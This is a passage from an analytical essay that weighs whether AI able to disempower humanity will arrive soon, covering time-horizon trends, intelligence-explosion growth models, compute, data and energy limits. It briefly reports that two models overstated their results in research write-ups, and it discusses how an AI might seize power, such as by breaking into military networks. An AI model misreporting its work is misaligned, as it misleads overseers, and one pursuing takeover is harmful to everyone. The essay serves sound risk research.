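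The gap is wider when the agent has to be reliable. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares these records with horizons he projects from a general index of AI capability. At 80 percent success, the projected horizon is 33 times the real one inside OpenAI and 41 times the real one inside Google. According to Faisal, Naam puts the real horizons at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Naam also finds that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections implied.

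Naam's comparison is a strong reason not to use METR's trend to forecast when AI will take over ordinary work. But an 80 percent horizon on real tasks is a harsh measure, because even a perfect agent would never reach 80 percent if a quarter of the tasks that employees assign are impossible or badly described. We can also infer little about the next ten years, let alone about 2100, from one slow period of four months.

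Judgment is now the most plausible candidate for a capacity that models lack. For METR's update, models designed tests of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Yet Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was rated "borderline above the bar" for its test designs, while a year earlier every model was "clearly below the bar". This fits Dung's claim that nobody has found an important capacity that fails to improve, although the improvement may come as much from new training methods as from scale. METR has too few tests of this kind to project how fast judgment will improve.

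### Landmark results in mathematics

In 2026 AI also solved problems that had defeated specialists for decades. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. By July a counterexample found in work with the AI model Fable had refuted the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample is very quick to check but that a brute-force search would be highly unlikely to find it.

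In November Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that both proofs have versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs.

The view that language models only rearrange what people have already worked out is no longer plausible. But people had stated all three problems precisely and could check the answers, so the results are strong evidence of capability in mathematics and much weaker evidence of generality. METR has found similar exponential trends in time horizons outside software, but at very different levels, and expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

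### Has powerful AI arrived in part?

Whether PAI has arrived depends on how finely one divides domains such as scientific research, the first that Dung mentions in his definition. If proving theorems counts as a domain, and mathematics gives enough power through its uses in computing and cryptography, some PAI already exists. If the domain is research as a whole, including choosing questions and judging results, the evidence from METR and OpenAI suggests that PAI has not arrived.

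On the finer division, PAI exists and humanity is still in charge. Dung can accept this, since he never claimed that every kind of PAI would be enough to disempower humanity. But a defender of premise 1 then has to say which abilities, beyond those that make a system PAI, would make it dangerous enough.

Seizing power could require a system to be reliable over many stages. Suppose a plan has ten stages, each as hard as a week's skilled work, and all must succeed. A system with a 50 percent chance at each stage has about a 0.1 percent chance of completing the plan. That rises to 11 percent if its chance at each stage is 80 percent, and to 90 percent if it is 99 percent. In mathematics, a system can fail a thousand times and publish the one proof that works. A system trying to disempower people might also retry some stages or run many copies at once, but a failed attempt to break into a military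 network could alert the people it has to defeat.

Sustained pursuit of a goal is another. An agent could have a week-long time horizon and still work for only a few hours on a task someone else chose, then stop. An earlier part of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, describes an automated "research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct its work, deciding what to study and which results to pursue. Neither these tasks nor the mathematical proofs show whether a system would keep to its own plan for months while circumstances changed and people tried to redirect it.

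Dung thinks present systems differ from full agents only in degree, and that agency may grow along with planning and reasoning. He adds that developers have incentives to build agency deliberately. Longer time horizons support his view on planning, since an agent can't debug a complex system without keeping to an aim through many setbacks. They give much less support to the idea that a system will form and keep aims beyond the task.

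METR's tasks also have no opponent, whereas premise 1 requires a system that would win against determined resistance. Progress in hacking helps defenders as well as attackers, because a model that finds a flaw in a network can also help the network's owners repair it. An AI could therefore become much more skilled without coming much closer to disempowering humanity, if its human opponents had equally good systems that they could trust.

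## Do doubts about an intelligence explosion count against near-term arrival?

AI now does some AI research, and some forecasters expect it to speed up its own development so much that dangerous systems arrive years earlier than past trends suggest. Philosophers have mostly discussed an extreme version of this idea, the singularity hypothesis, which Thorstad argues against in *Against the singularity hypothesis*. As he describes it, the hypothesis makes three claims: AI systems will become able to improve their own general intelligence, their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for a sustained period, and this growth will continue until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people and control humanity's future.

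The mathematician I. J. Good gave the basic argument in the 1960s. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, and Good concluded that there would be an "intelligence explosion".

Thorstad stresses how fast intelligence would have to grow. If it grew by 2 percent a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold, and if it doubled every two years, it would take 20. Most defenders have faster growth in mind. In a model that Nick Bostrom presented in 2014, an AI's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold in just under 18 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Growth can follow such a curve for a while and then slow down. A famous 1960 model predicted that world population would become infinite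 in 2026, but by 2019 the United Nations expected it to level off at about 11 billion.

One reader of *Summary*, a short Effective Altruism Forum post about Thorstad's paper, asked why the growth would have to last more than a few days. The reply was that a brief acceleration would resemble population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but hardly a break in history. The reader has a point about disempowerment, because a system might be able to take over long before it was a thousand times more intelligent than a person.

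### Reasons to expect slower growth

Thorstad thinks that such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence, and he gives four reasons to doubt that the growth would last.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where each catch takes longer because the easy fish go first. A billion dollars of drug research led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors found that research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014. Chips kept improving at the pace of Moore's law only because companies put far more labor and money into them. Thorstad adds that the difficulty lies in the problems and not in the people working on them, so AI systems doing research would face it too.

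Bottlenecks can hold up a whole process. If nine-tenths of the steps in a computation become instantaneous and the rest take as long as before, the computation becomes only ten times faster. Better hardware also requires mines, power stations and chip factories, and nobody can suddenly build these thousands of times faster.

Chips also face physical limits. Packing in more transistors makes a chip harder to power and cool, and the smallest transistors are only about ten atoms wide.

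Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. Exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction. Leading chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

This last argument depends heavily on the choice of scale. In chess ratings, a lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, so a program whose rating rises steadily improves its odds against a fixed opponent exponentially. Thorstad invites defenders of the hypothesis to supply a measure of performance that grows exponentially. METR's time horizon, introduced after his paper appeared, is a candidate, but defenders who use it still have to explain why an AI that can do tasks twice as long is twice as intelligent.

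### The arguments of Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then argues that the leading philosophical defenses of the hypothesis do not overcome these doubts. Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis", the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. On this thesis, an AI that is 10 percent more intelligent than its predecessor can design a successor at least 10 percent more intelligent than itself. As evidence, Chalmers compares Alan Turing with an average human. He says their design abilities differed by a relatively small amount, but Turing designed a computer and the average human designed nothing of importance.

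Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It can't show that returns would stay high through many rounds of self-improvement. Using it this way also conflates intelligence with design ability, since some of Turing's contemporaries were presumably more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

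In Bostrom's model, the speed at which intelligence grows is the skilled effort going into AI ("optimization power") divided by the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence ("recalcitrance"). Suppose an AI does the research on itself, so that effort is proportional to its intelligence, I. If recalcitrance stays constant, this speed is proportional to I, and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls as 1/I, the speed is proportional to I², which gives the curve that becomes infinite at 18 months.

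Bostrom motivates the falling recalcitrance by supposing that a system's capacity doubles every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says would roughly match Moore's law combined with progress in software. Thorstad objects that the transistor counts tracked by Moore's law do not measure intelligence, and that the effort behind them was not constant, since a doubling took eighteen times as much effort by the end of the period. Bostrom also suggests larger training datasets, faster hardware and a single decisive insight. Thorstad considers the first two plausible sources of improvement but sees no reason why they would produce an explosion, and he thinks the third merely restates the hope that one will happen.

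### The reply from growth theory

Economists have a standard way to represent ideas becoming harder to find, and with it one can work out when this effect would prevent an explosion. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply it to AI software, building on earlier work by Davidson and Daniel Eth. They let S stand for the level of software, measured roughly by how many copies of an AI a developer can run on the same hardware, with gains in ability converted into extra copies. If R is the amount of research effort, and one leaves out the computing power that experiments need, S grows at this rate:

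(1/S) × dS/dt = a × R^λ × S^(−β)

Here a is a constant, and β reflects how quickly improvements get harder to find. The exponent λ reflects how much extra effort helps. It is usually below 1, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work.

While humans do the research, R can grow only as fast as companies hire people. Once AI does all of it, R is proportional to S, because better software means more AI researchers. The growth rate of S then varies as S^(λ−β). Improvements still get harder to find, but growth slows only if β is greater than λ.

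Each doubling of S takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows three cases in which β is 0.5 and the first doubling takes three months, the doubling time Davidson and Houlden assume for recent software progress.

| λ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 93% | 22 months |
| 0.5 | 100% | 30 months |
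| 0.4 | 107% | 42 months |

With λ at 0.6, the doublings shorten so quickly that the formula gives infinite software in less than four years. In practice, growth would stop at some limit before then. With λ at 0.4, growth keeps slowing, as Thorstad expects, yet software still improves a thousandfold in three and a half years. Whether there is an explosion in the strict sense therefore matters less for predicting the next decade than for predicting the long run. How soon AI can do all the research, and how fast progress is at that point, may matter more.

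Thorstad's own example also fits the growth model surprisingly well. If chips doubled in capacity every two years from 1971 to 2014, they doubled about 21 times, while research effort, which rose eighteen-fold, doubled just over four times. Each doubling of effort therefore went with about five doublings of capacity. If chips had done the research on themselves, so that effort rose in step with capacity, progress would have sped up. The eighteen-fold increase therefore does little to weaken Bostrom's argument. The objection that transistor counts do not measure intelligence is much stronger.

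Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, make a similar argument about the whole economy. They ask whether AI that can replace human workers would raise economic growth to 30 percent a year or more. In their model, people can spend the extra output on more machines and AI workers as well as on research. Even if each doubling of research effort produces only about a third of a doubling in productivity, as Bloom and his co-authors estimated for the United States, growth in the model accelerates as long as doubling the stock of machines and AI workers raises output by more than about 60 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

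The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) criticizes such models for being extremely sensitive to their assumptions. Growth eventually levels off if returns to capital are slightly too low, but output goes to infinity if they are slightly higher. Someone also has to consume the additional output. A pizzeria that keeps getting better at making pizza will eventually run out of people who want more. These are good reasons to doubt growth of 30 percent a year, but they are weaker reasons to doubt rapid progress in AI itself, since an AI company can use better software without selling anything to the public. The same essay predicts an intelligence explosion and faster scientific progress.

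### How strong are the returns to AI research?

Economists usually report the ratio λ/β, which they call r. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort put into it doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else holds it back, progress speeds up when r is above 1 and slows down when r is below 1.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for several kinds of software. The economic model in *GATE* (2025) uses their figure of about 1.25. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cite newer estimates by Ho and Whitfill for three areas of AI research.

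| Field | Estimate of r | Uncertainty | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US productivity | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06, if effort helps at all | Erdil and colleagues |
| The chess program Stockfish | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
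| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Three areas of AI research | 1.2 to 1.9 | Substantial | Chan and colleagues |
| AI software after full automation | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 | Davidson and Houlden |

Most estimates of r for software are above 1, but most of their ranges include values below 1. The best data are for chess, where the estimate is below 1, though not significantly so. The chess estimate also depends heavily on the method. Dividing the growth of results by the growth of effort, as in the calculation for Moore's law above, gives 2.4 for Stockfish, almost three times the estimate from the more careful analysis. If the Moore's law calculation overstates r for chips by a similar factor, the true value is still well above 1.

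Erdil and colleagues also found a weakness in the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. In the US productivity data from Bloom and his co-authors, the number of researchers and productivity rose together so closely that 67 years of data are worth only about three independent observations. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. This weakens one support for Thorstad's argument, but it doesn't help people who predict an explosion, because their models depend on more research effort bringing faster progress.

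Davidson and Houlden reached their figure of 1.2 by adjusting the estimate for computer vision five times. They doubled it because better training makes models more capable as well as cheaper, then raised it again, to about 4, for improvements made after the main training run. They then lowered it because their scenario has no growth in computing power and because returns tend to diminish over time. Without the doubling, the result would be below 1. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that progress would accelerate after full automation, and describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

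A high r might not be enough for an intelligence explosion, because AI researchers also need computing power for experiments. If the number of researchers grows while the supply of chips stays the same, each has less computing power to work with. Davidson and Houlden allow for this by multiplying λ by a factor α, which they set at 0.5. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, as in the first row of the earlier table, this turns acceleration into deceleration, so each doubling takes about 15 percent longer than the last. Chan and colleagues report that limited data suggest an explosion based on software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow that much, and researchers can sometimes learn how a method will work in a large model by testing it in a very small one.

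Tasks that only humans can do are another possible bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models gains in software efficiency, which increase the amount of AI labor, separately from gains in capability, which reduce the share of research tasks that still need a person. In this model, the slower of these two processes eventually determines how fast research capacity grows. A company could have millions of AI researchers and still have to wait for a few people to decide which experiments are worth running.

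None of this refutes Thorstad, who does not claim that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible. He points out that several models of explosive growth already include them, and maintains that defenders must still give strong reasons for their growth assumptions. The estimates of r are a better attempt at this than the arguments from Turing and Moore's law. But they come from past human research and cover a limited range of improvement, so they cannot establish that r would stay above 1 while software improved by many orders of magnitude.

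Thorstad's argument concerns the intelligence of individual systems, while the growth models describe total research labor. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI could match expert researchers at today's running costs, one leading company's computers could do the work of at least millions of top researchers. Such a workforce could transform AI research even if no single system were much more intelligent than a person.

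### What the arrival premise needs

Dung's premise 1 does not depend on an intelligence explosion, because ordinary research at a steady pace might make it true by 2100. Most of Thorstad's objections concern what would happen after AI approaches human intelligence, so someone who accepts all of them can still expect human-level AI in the 2030s.

But the objections matter to premise 1 in another way. Thorstad lists three difficulties for arguments about AI risk that don't assume an intelligence explosion. First, if powerful AI develops slowly, rivals have time to catch up and people have time to react, so a single system is less likely to become dominant. Second, if AI is only somewhat better than people at hacking or persuasion, it is harder to see how it could destroy or permanently disempower humanity. He notes that even deliberately using every existing nuclear weapon would probably not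 cause a catastrophe on that scale. Third, if the danger is further away, people have less reason to act now.

The first two difficulties bear directly on premise 1, because Dung counts a system as capable of disempowering humanity only if it would succeed when it tried. An intelligence explosion is one way a system could get far enough ahead of its opponents to succeed. Without one, a defender of the premise needs another explanation of how the system would succeed, such as very large numbers of copies, or control over weapons and infrastructure that people have voluntarily given it. Doubts about an explosion should therefore lower confidence in premise 1 somewhat, even if they don't change the expected date for AGI.

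These doubts affect forecasts for the next ten or fifteen years more strongly. Suppose that dangerous AI is twenty years away at the present pace of research, but that in five years AI begins to do the research and progress becomes three times as fast. The remaining fifteen years of progress would then take five, and dangerous AI would arrive in ten years. Counting from 2026, that means 2036 with the speed-up and 2046 without it. Both dates are early enough for Dung's argument, but only 2036 fits a forecast of arrival in the 2030s.

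### Forecasts that rely on automated research

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring about perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. Their model includes diminishing returns from ideas becoming harder to find and from researchers getting in each other's way, but they argue that research effort would grow fast enough to outweigh both. In their conservative scenario, total research effort increases ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers, or about fivefold a year.

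This forecast begins after AI has reached human parity, so it gives no reason to expect parity soon. If MacAskill and Moorhouse are wrong about the decade that follows, AI could still reach parity on the same date, but people would have much longer to adapt.

The dates in *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in April 2025, depend on automated research. Its original median forecast put eight months between a superhuman coder and an AI researcher far better than any human, and another five months between that researcher and an AI superintelligent in every cognitive domain. Davidson and Houlden estimate very roughly that this would fit ten years of progress at the recent pace into thirteen months. If a superhuman coder appeared in 2027 and progress continued at the recent pace, superintelligence would not arrive until about 2037.

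Davidson and Houlden's own forecast is more cautious. They imagine AI that could replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They guess that software progress would at first be about eight times as fast as in recent years, with a range from two to 32. They give about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of overall AI progress would then fit into a single year, and about a 20 percent chance for ten years. These figures assume that companies never pause to check whether the new systems are safe.

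In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, released a new model that put the full automation of coding several years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. The date moved mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before it could take over coding completely. Partial automation may bring later milestones forward, so a forecast can depend on automated research well before any intelligence explosion begins.

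### Has AI begun to speed up AI research?

By some measures, AI companies have already automated much of their work. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, report that AI's share of the approved code at Anthropic rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026. The share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. Chan and colleagues think the resulting productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, but are probably approaching it.

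These shares do not measure the speed of research. If writing code takes up 40 percent of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the researcher gets through projects only about 1.7 times as fast. The gain would be smaller if the researcher spent some of the saved time checking the AI's work, or if experiments took as long to run as before.

Models have done much worse when asked to come up with new research ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published by Epoch AI in October 2026, tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, and since they already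 knew of the method, their results are weak evidence of their ability to invent one.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar gap in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Two questions and one training method are a small sample, and models are improving quickly. Still, both studies suggest that AI is much closer to automating the engineering in AI research than to automating the work of choosing and judging ideas.

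The most direct evidence about speed comes from Google DeepMind, which reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). The company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

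However, in an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). He meant AI helping to build its successors, which can happen without an intelligence explosion.

His remark does not necessarily conflict with the October report. AI could be doing a lot of useful research while the remaining problems get harder, so that progress continues at the same rate. Semiconductor companies similarly multiplied their research effort and only maintained the usual pace of Moore's law. AI's contribution may also have grown between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have exaggerated it. To tell these explanations apart, outsiders would need to know how companies divide their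 spending between researchers, experiments and AI labor. Chan and colleagues want governments to make companies report this.

A forecaster who simply extends the trend in METR's time horizons or DeepMind's index does not have to settle this question, because those trends already include whatever help AI has given researchers so far. Forecasts such as *AI 2027*, in which progress becomes several times faster than the trend, need further evidence. In October, DeepMind had not yet seen such an acceleration.

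## Could technical or economic limits delay dangerous AI for decades?

AI could become dangerous through steady progress, without an intelligence explosion, but that progress might become too expensive, run short of training text or electricity, or reach a problem that no amount of computing power can solve. Even if laboratories keep producing more capable systems, the rest of the world might take decades to put them to use. A twenty-year delay would refute most forecasts for the 2030s, but Dung's premise 1 would be false only if the delay lasted until 2100.

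### The price of lower error

The scaling laws that Dung cites also support an objection to his view, which the philosopher Toby Ord sets out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). A language model's loss, or average prediction error, falls only as the 0.05 power of training compute, so halving it takes about a million (2²⁰) times as much compute. Ord notes that computer scientists rarely consider a problem practical to solve when the resources it requires grow this steeply. He thinks AI progress has been impressive for the time it took but poor for the resources it used. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he says developers have managed one such halving, a second would take a million times more compute again, and a third would probably mean "game over".

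The table applies the same law to some actual and projected increases, using Ord's compute figures for the GPT models.

| Increase in compute | Example | Fall in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | From GPT-4 to 10²⁶ operations | 8% |
| 70-fold | One generation of GPT models | 19% |
| 5,000-fold | From GPT-2 to GPT-4 | 35% |
| 1 million-fold | Ord's halving | 50% |
| 10 billion-fold | The growth Dung expects from 2025 to 2100 | 68% |

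If the law held over the whole range, GPT-4's loss was only about a third lower than GPT-2's. Yet GPT-2 often lost the thread of a story within a page, while GPT-4 could pass professional exams. Small reductions in average error can bring large gains in ability because most words in a text are easy to predict. A model that already gets those right has to improve on the hard ones, such as those in the next line of a proof, which take knowledge or reasoning. Errors also compound. If a single mistake ruins a 500-step task, a model that errs on 1 percent of steps succeeds about 0.7 percent of the time. Cutting its errors by 35 percent raises that to almost 4 percent. Nobody knows which abilities would come with the next halving of the loss.

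Ord gives better algorithms little weight, pointing out that they lower the constant in the formula without changing its steep exponent. He is right about the exponent, but the lower constant still makes a large difference. By his figures, compute grows fourfold a year while algorithms cut the compute needed by two-thirds. Effective compute would therefore increase a million-fold in less than six years, compared with ten years from compute growth alone.

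Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 models is stronger evidence against using the paradox to predict a slowdown. Most of these models are far more capable than GPT-4, but their training used less than five times GPT-4's 2 × 10²⁵ operations. That increase alone would have cut the loss by only about 8 percent, so most of the improvement must have come from other sources, such as better algorithms, better data and reinforcement learning.

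Those sources may also have limits. In reinforcement learning, a model can work on a problem for hours and learn little more than whether its final answer was right. A February 2026 reply in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord* notes that initial training, reinforcement learning and using more computation to answer each behave differently, and that nobody knows whether more good ideas for scaling will follow.

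Whether the rising cost is worth paying depends on what the extra ability earns. A participant in the same discussion finds it implausible that a model that can do tasks twice as long is worth exactly twice as much, as a simple calculation from a fixed hourly wage would imply. If it were, companies would lose out whenever doubling the length of the tasks more than doubled the cost. *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* suggests why the model might be worth more. A single $100,000 query could be worth far more than a thousand $100 queries if it solves an open research problem that the others do not. The mathematical results of 2026 show that AI can solve such problems, but not how often the solution will be worth the price.

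Ord's paradox is therefore a good reason to doubt that raw compute will take language models to AGI, but a weak reason to expect slow progress. Dung's hypothesis allows for "moderate adjustments" to present models, and by 2026 such adjustments seem to have produced most of the progress.

### Running out of human text

Language models also need text to learn from. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) estimate when developers will have used all the public text that people have written. In an updated version, they put the searchable web at about 510 trillion tokens, each about four-fifths of an English word. They assume that 10 to 40 percent of this is good enough for training, and that training on the same text repeatedly can be worth up to five times as much as training on it once, which gives a usable stock of about 400 trillion tokens. The largest training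 sets in 2024 had about 10 trillion tokens and were growing 2.4-fold a year, so they would reach the limit in a little over four years. Their median estimate for that date is 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

Training a model on all of this text in the most efficient way would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. That is 500 times the ceiling for most of the 2026 Claude models, so a shortage of text need not have limited them. Developers who train a small model on an unusually large amount of text would run out of text sooner.

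The shortage matters much more for Dung's projection to 2100. The text needed for efficient training grows roughly as the square root of compute. His increase of ten orders of magnitude in compute would allow a run of about 4 × 10³⁶ operations, which would need about 9,000 times the usable stock of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people upload between 180 and 500 trillion tokens a year. Even at the higher figure, another 75 years of writing would fall short by a factor of about a hundred. All the images and videos on the web would add the equivalent of only about 1,650 trillion tokens. If AGI needs anything like the full increase in compute, models will have to learn mostly from data other than human writing, or learn much more from each example. Ord points out that the human mind reaches general intelligence without reading an entire internet, which means that much more efficient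 learning must be possible.

Models can also learn from text that models have produced, but this can make their output worse. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a series of language models, each on the output of the one before. The output got worse with each generation, until a passage about medieval architecture had turned into a list of jackrabbits. Rare information disappears first. If one sentence in a thousand mentions a particular fact, and a model generates a thousand sentences to train the next one, there is a 37 percent chance that none of them will mention it. In that case, no later model can learn the fact.

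That experiment mostly replaced human text with synthetic text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) reports that collapse, defined as errors that grow without limit from one generation to the next, no longer occurs if developers keep the human text and add each generation's output to it. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reports that collapse generally persists in mixtures unless the synthetic share shrinks toward zero, but it uses a less demanding definition, which counts any mixture that does worse than the same amount of purely human text. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes both among the eight definitions in use. *Position* (2025) adds that collapse isn't inevitable even when the human share of the data falls toward zero, as it does when synthetic text keeps accumulating.

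*Strong Model Collapse* uses a purely human training set of the same size as its standard. That standard matters less in practice for a developer who has already used all the human text and so can't choose such a set. But even if models avoid collapse and their errors stay bounded, they could stop improving. To improve, a model needs information that its own output lacks. In mathematics and coding, it can get this from a program that checks its answers. The shortage of human text could still slow progress in fields such as law or diplomacy, where a program can't determine which answer is right.

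### Electricity and money

The rapid growth in compute can't continue for long, because it would soon need more power than any country produces. Suppose the largest training site draws one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. If its compute grows 4.5-fold a year and its chips become 40 percent more efficient a year, its power demand more than triples annually. It would pass the average electricity output of the United States in a little over five years. Companies can spread training over several sites and build their own power stations, but neither would let growth continue at this rate into the late 2030s.

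Money may run short sooner. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion in future spending, by Bloomberg's count (*Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*). The total covers data centers, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some items unrelated to AI. The build-out has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than their businesses bring in. They can cover the difference from savings or by borrowing, but only while investors and lenders expect the spending to pay off.

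The world could afford much more. If the companies had to pay the entire $3 trillion in a single year, it would be less than 3 percent of world output. Cotra's projection, on which Dung relies, also includes a limit on spending. A collapse in investment could still cause a long delay. Suppose that dangerous AI needs a thousand times more compute than developers can afford today, and that methods don't improve. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, the wait is less than five years. If growth falls to 36 percent a year, the average rate in Dung's projection, the wait is more than 22 years. A financial crash could therefore move arrival from the early 2030s to about 2050, even without any scientific obstacle. Dung's premise would still come true, because its deadline is half a century later.

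### Does AGI need a new method?

More compute, text and money would not be enough if present methods lack something essential. Cappelen and colleagues mention the view that planning cannot come from scale and will require a fundamentally new design. The computer scientist Yann LeCun similarly holds that human-level intelligence requires an internal model of how the world works, and that language models lack one. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy observes that a large enough neural network could represent such a model in principle, so LeCun's argument depends on the claim that networks cannot learn one from text alone. Guerzhoy finds that a surprising number of skeptical arguments are claims about what networks can learn, even when they seem to be about what a network could represent.

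If LeCun is right, dangerous AI may have to wait for an invention, and nobody can say whether that would take three years or fifty. Current language models are based on a design published in 2017, and the training methods behind their recent gains in reasoning became prominent only in 2024. Dung says that other breakthroughs could make AGI possible by 2100 even if scaling fails.

AI models can now complete longer tasks than before, which has weakened the claim about planning, and developers now train them on the results of the models' own actions as well as on text. The claim may still hold for plans that last months or for action in the physical world.

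Many researchers share the doubt about present methods. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed the field for its report on the future of AI research (AAAI 2025). According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 76 percent of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI.

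Of the survey's 475 respondents, two-thirds worked mainly in universities, about a fifth were students, and only 19 percent worked in corporate research. They could also choose which topics to answer questions about. Slightly over half answered the questions on reasoning and 31 percent those on robots and other embodied AI, so the 76 percent may describe a smaller, self-selected group. But another survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), had a similar result, with only 27 percent of participants agreeing that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. Safety researchers were much more inclined to agree, averaging 3.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.40 for academics and 2.29 for engineers. The size of any majority on this question therefore depends a good deal on who is surveyed.

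Even a perfectly representative majority would show only that researchers expect AGI to need something new, not that they expect it late. The survey by Grace and colleagues, which produced the HLMI date of 2047, also polled AI researchers. The two results are consistent if many researchers expect new methods within a few decades. The AAAI report's own chapter on embodied AI reports "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to agents that match or exceed human performance.

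AAAI also asked what share of symbolic techniques, which use explicit rules and logic, AI would need for human-level reasoning, and 61.8 percent of respondents said at least half. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are some evidence against this view, because AI models wrote the arguments, although symbolic software checked several of the proofs.

The majority's view is a fair objection to Dung's claim that scaling is the best-supported route to AGI, but it gives much less reason to doubt that people will find some route by 2100.

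### Arguments that human-level AI is impossible

A few critics argue that no method will ever produce human-level AI. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the entrepreneur and scientist Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that human intelligence comes from a complex system, the brain and body, whose parts and interactions keep changing and which never settles into a repeating pattern. They think no mathematics can model such a system well enough to reproduce what it does. They conclude that no computer will have human-level intelligence, because a computer can run only what people can express mathematically.

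If this argument were sound, it would defeat the thousand-year version of the arrival premise as well as the dated ones, at least for AGI. Its weakest step is the assumption that a machine must model the human system to match human achievements. Chess programs beat every grandmaster without modeling a grandmaster's brain. Approximate models of complex systems can also be very useful, as weather forecasts are, even though nobody can predict the atmosphere exactly.

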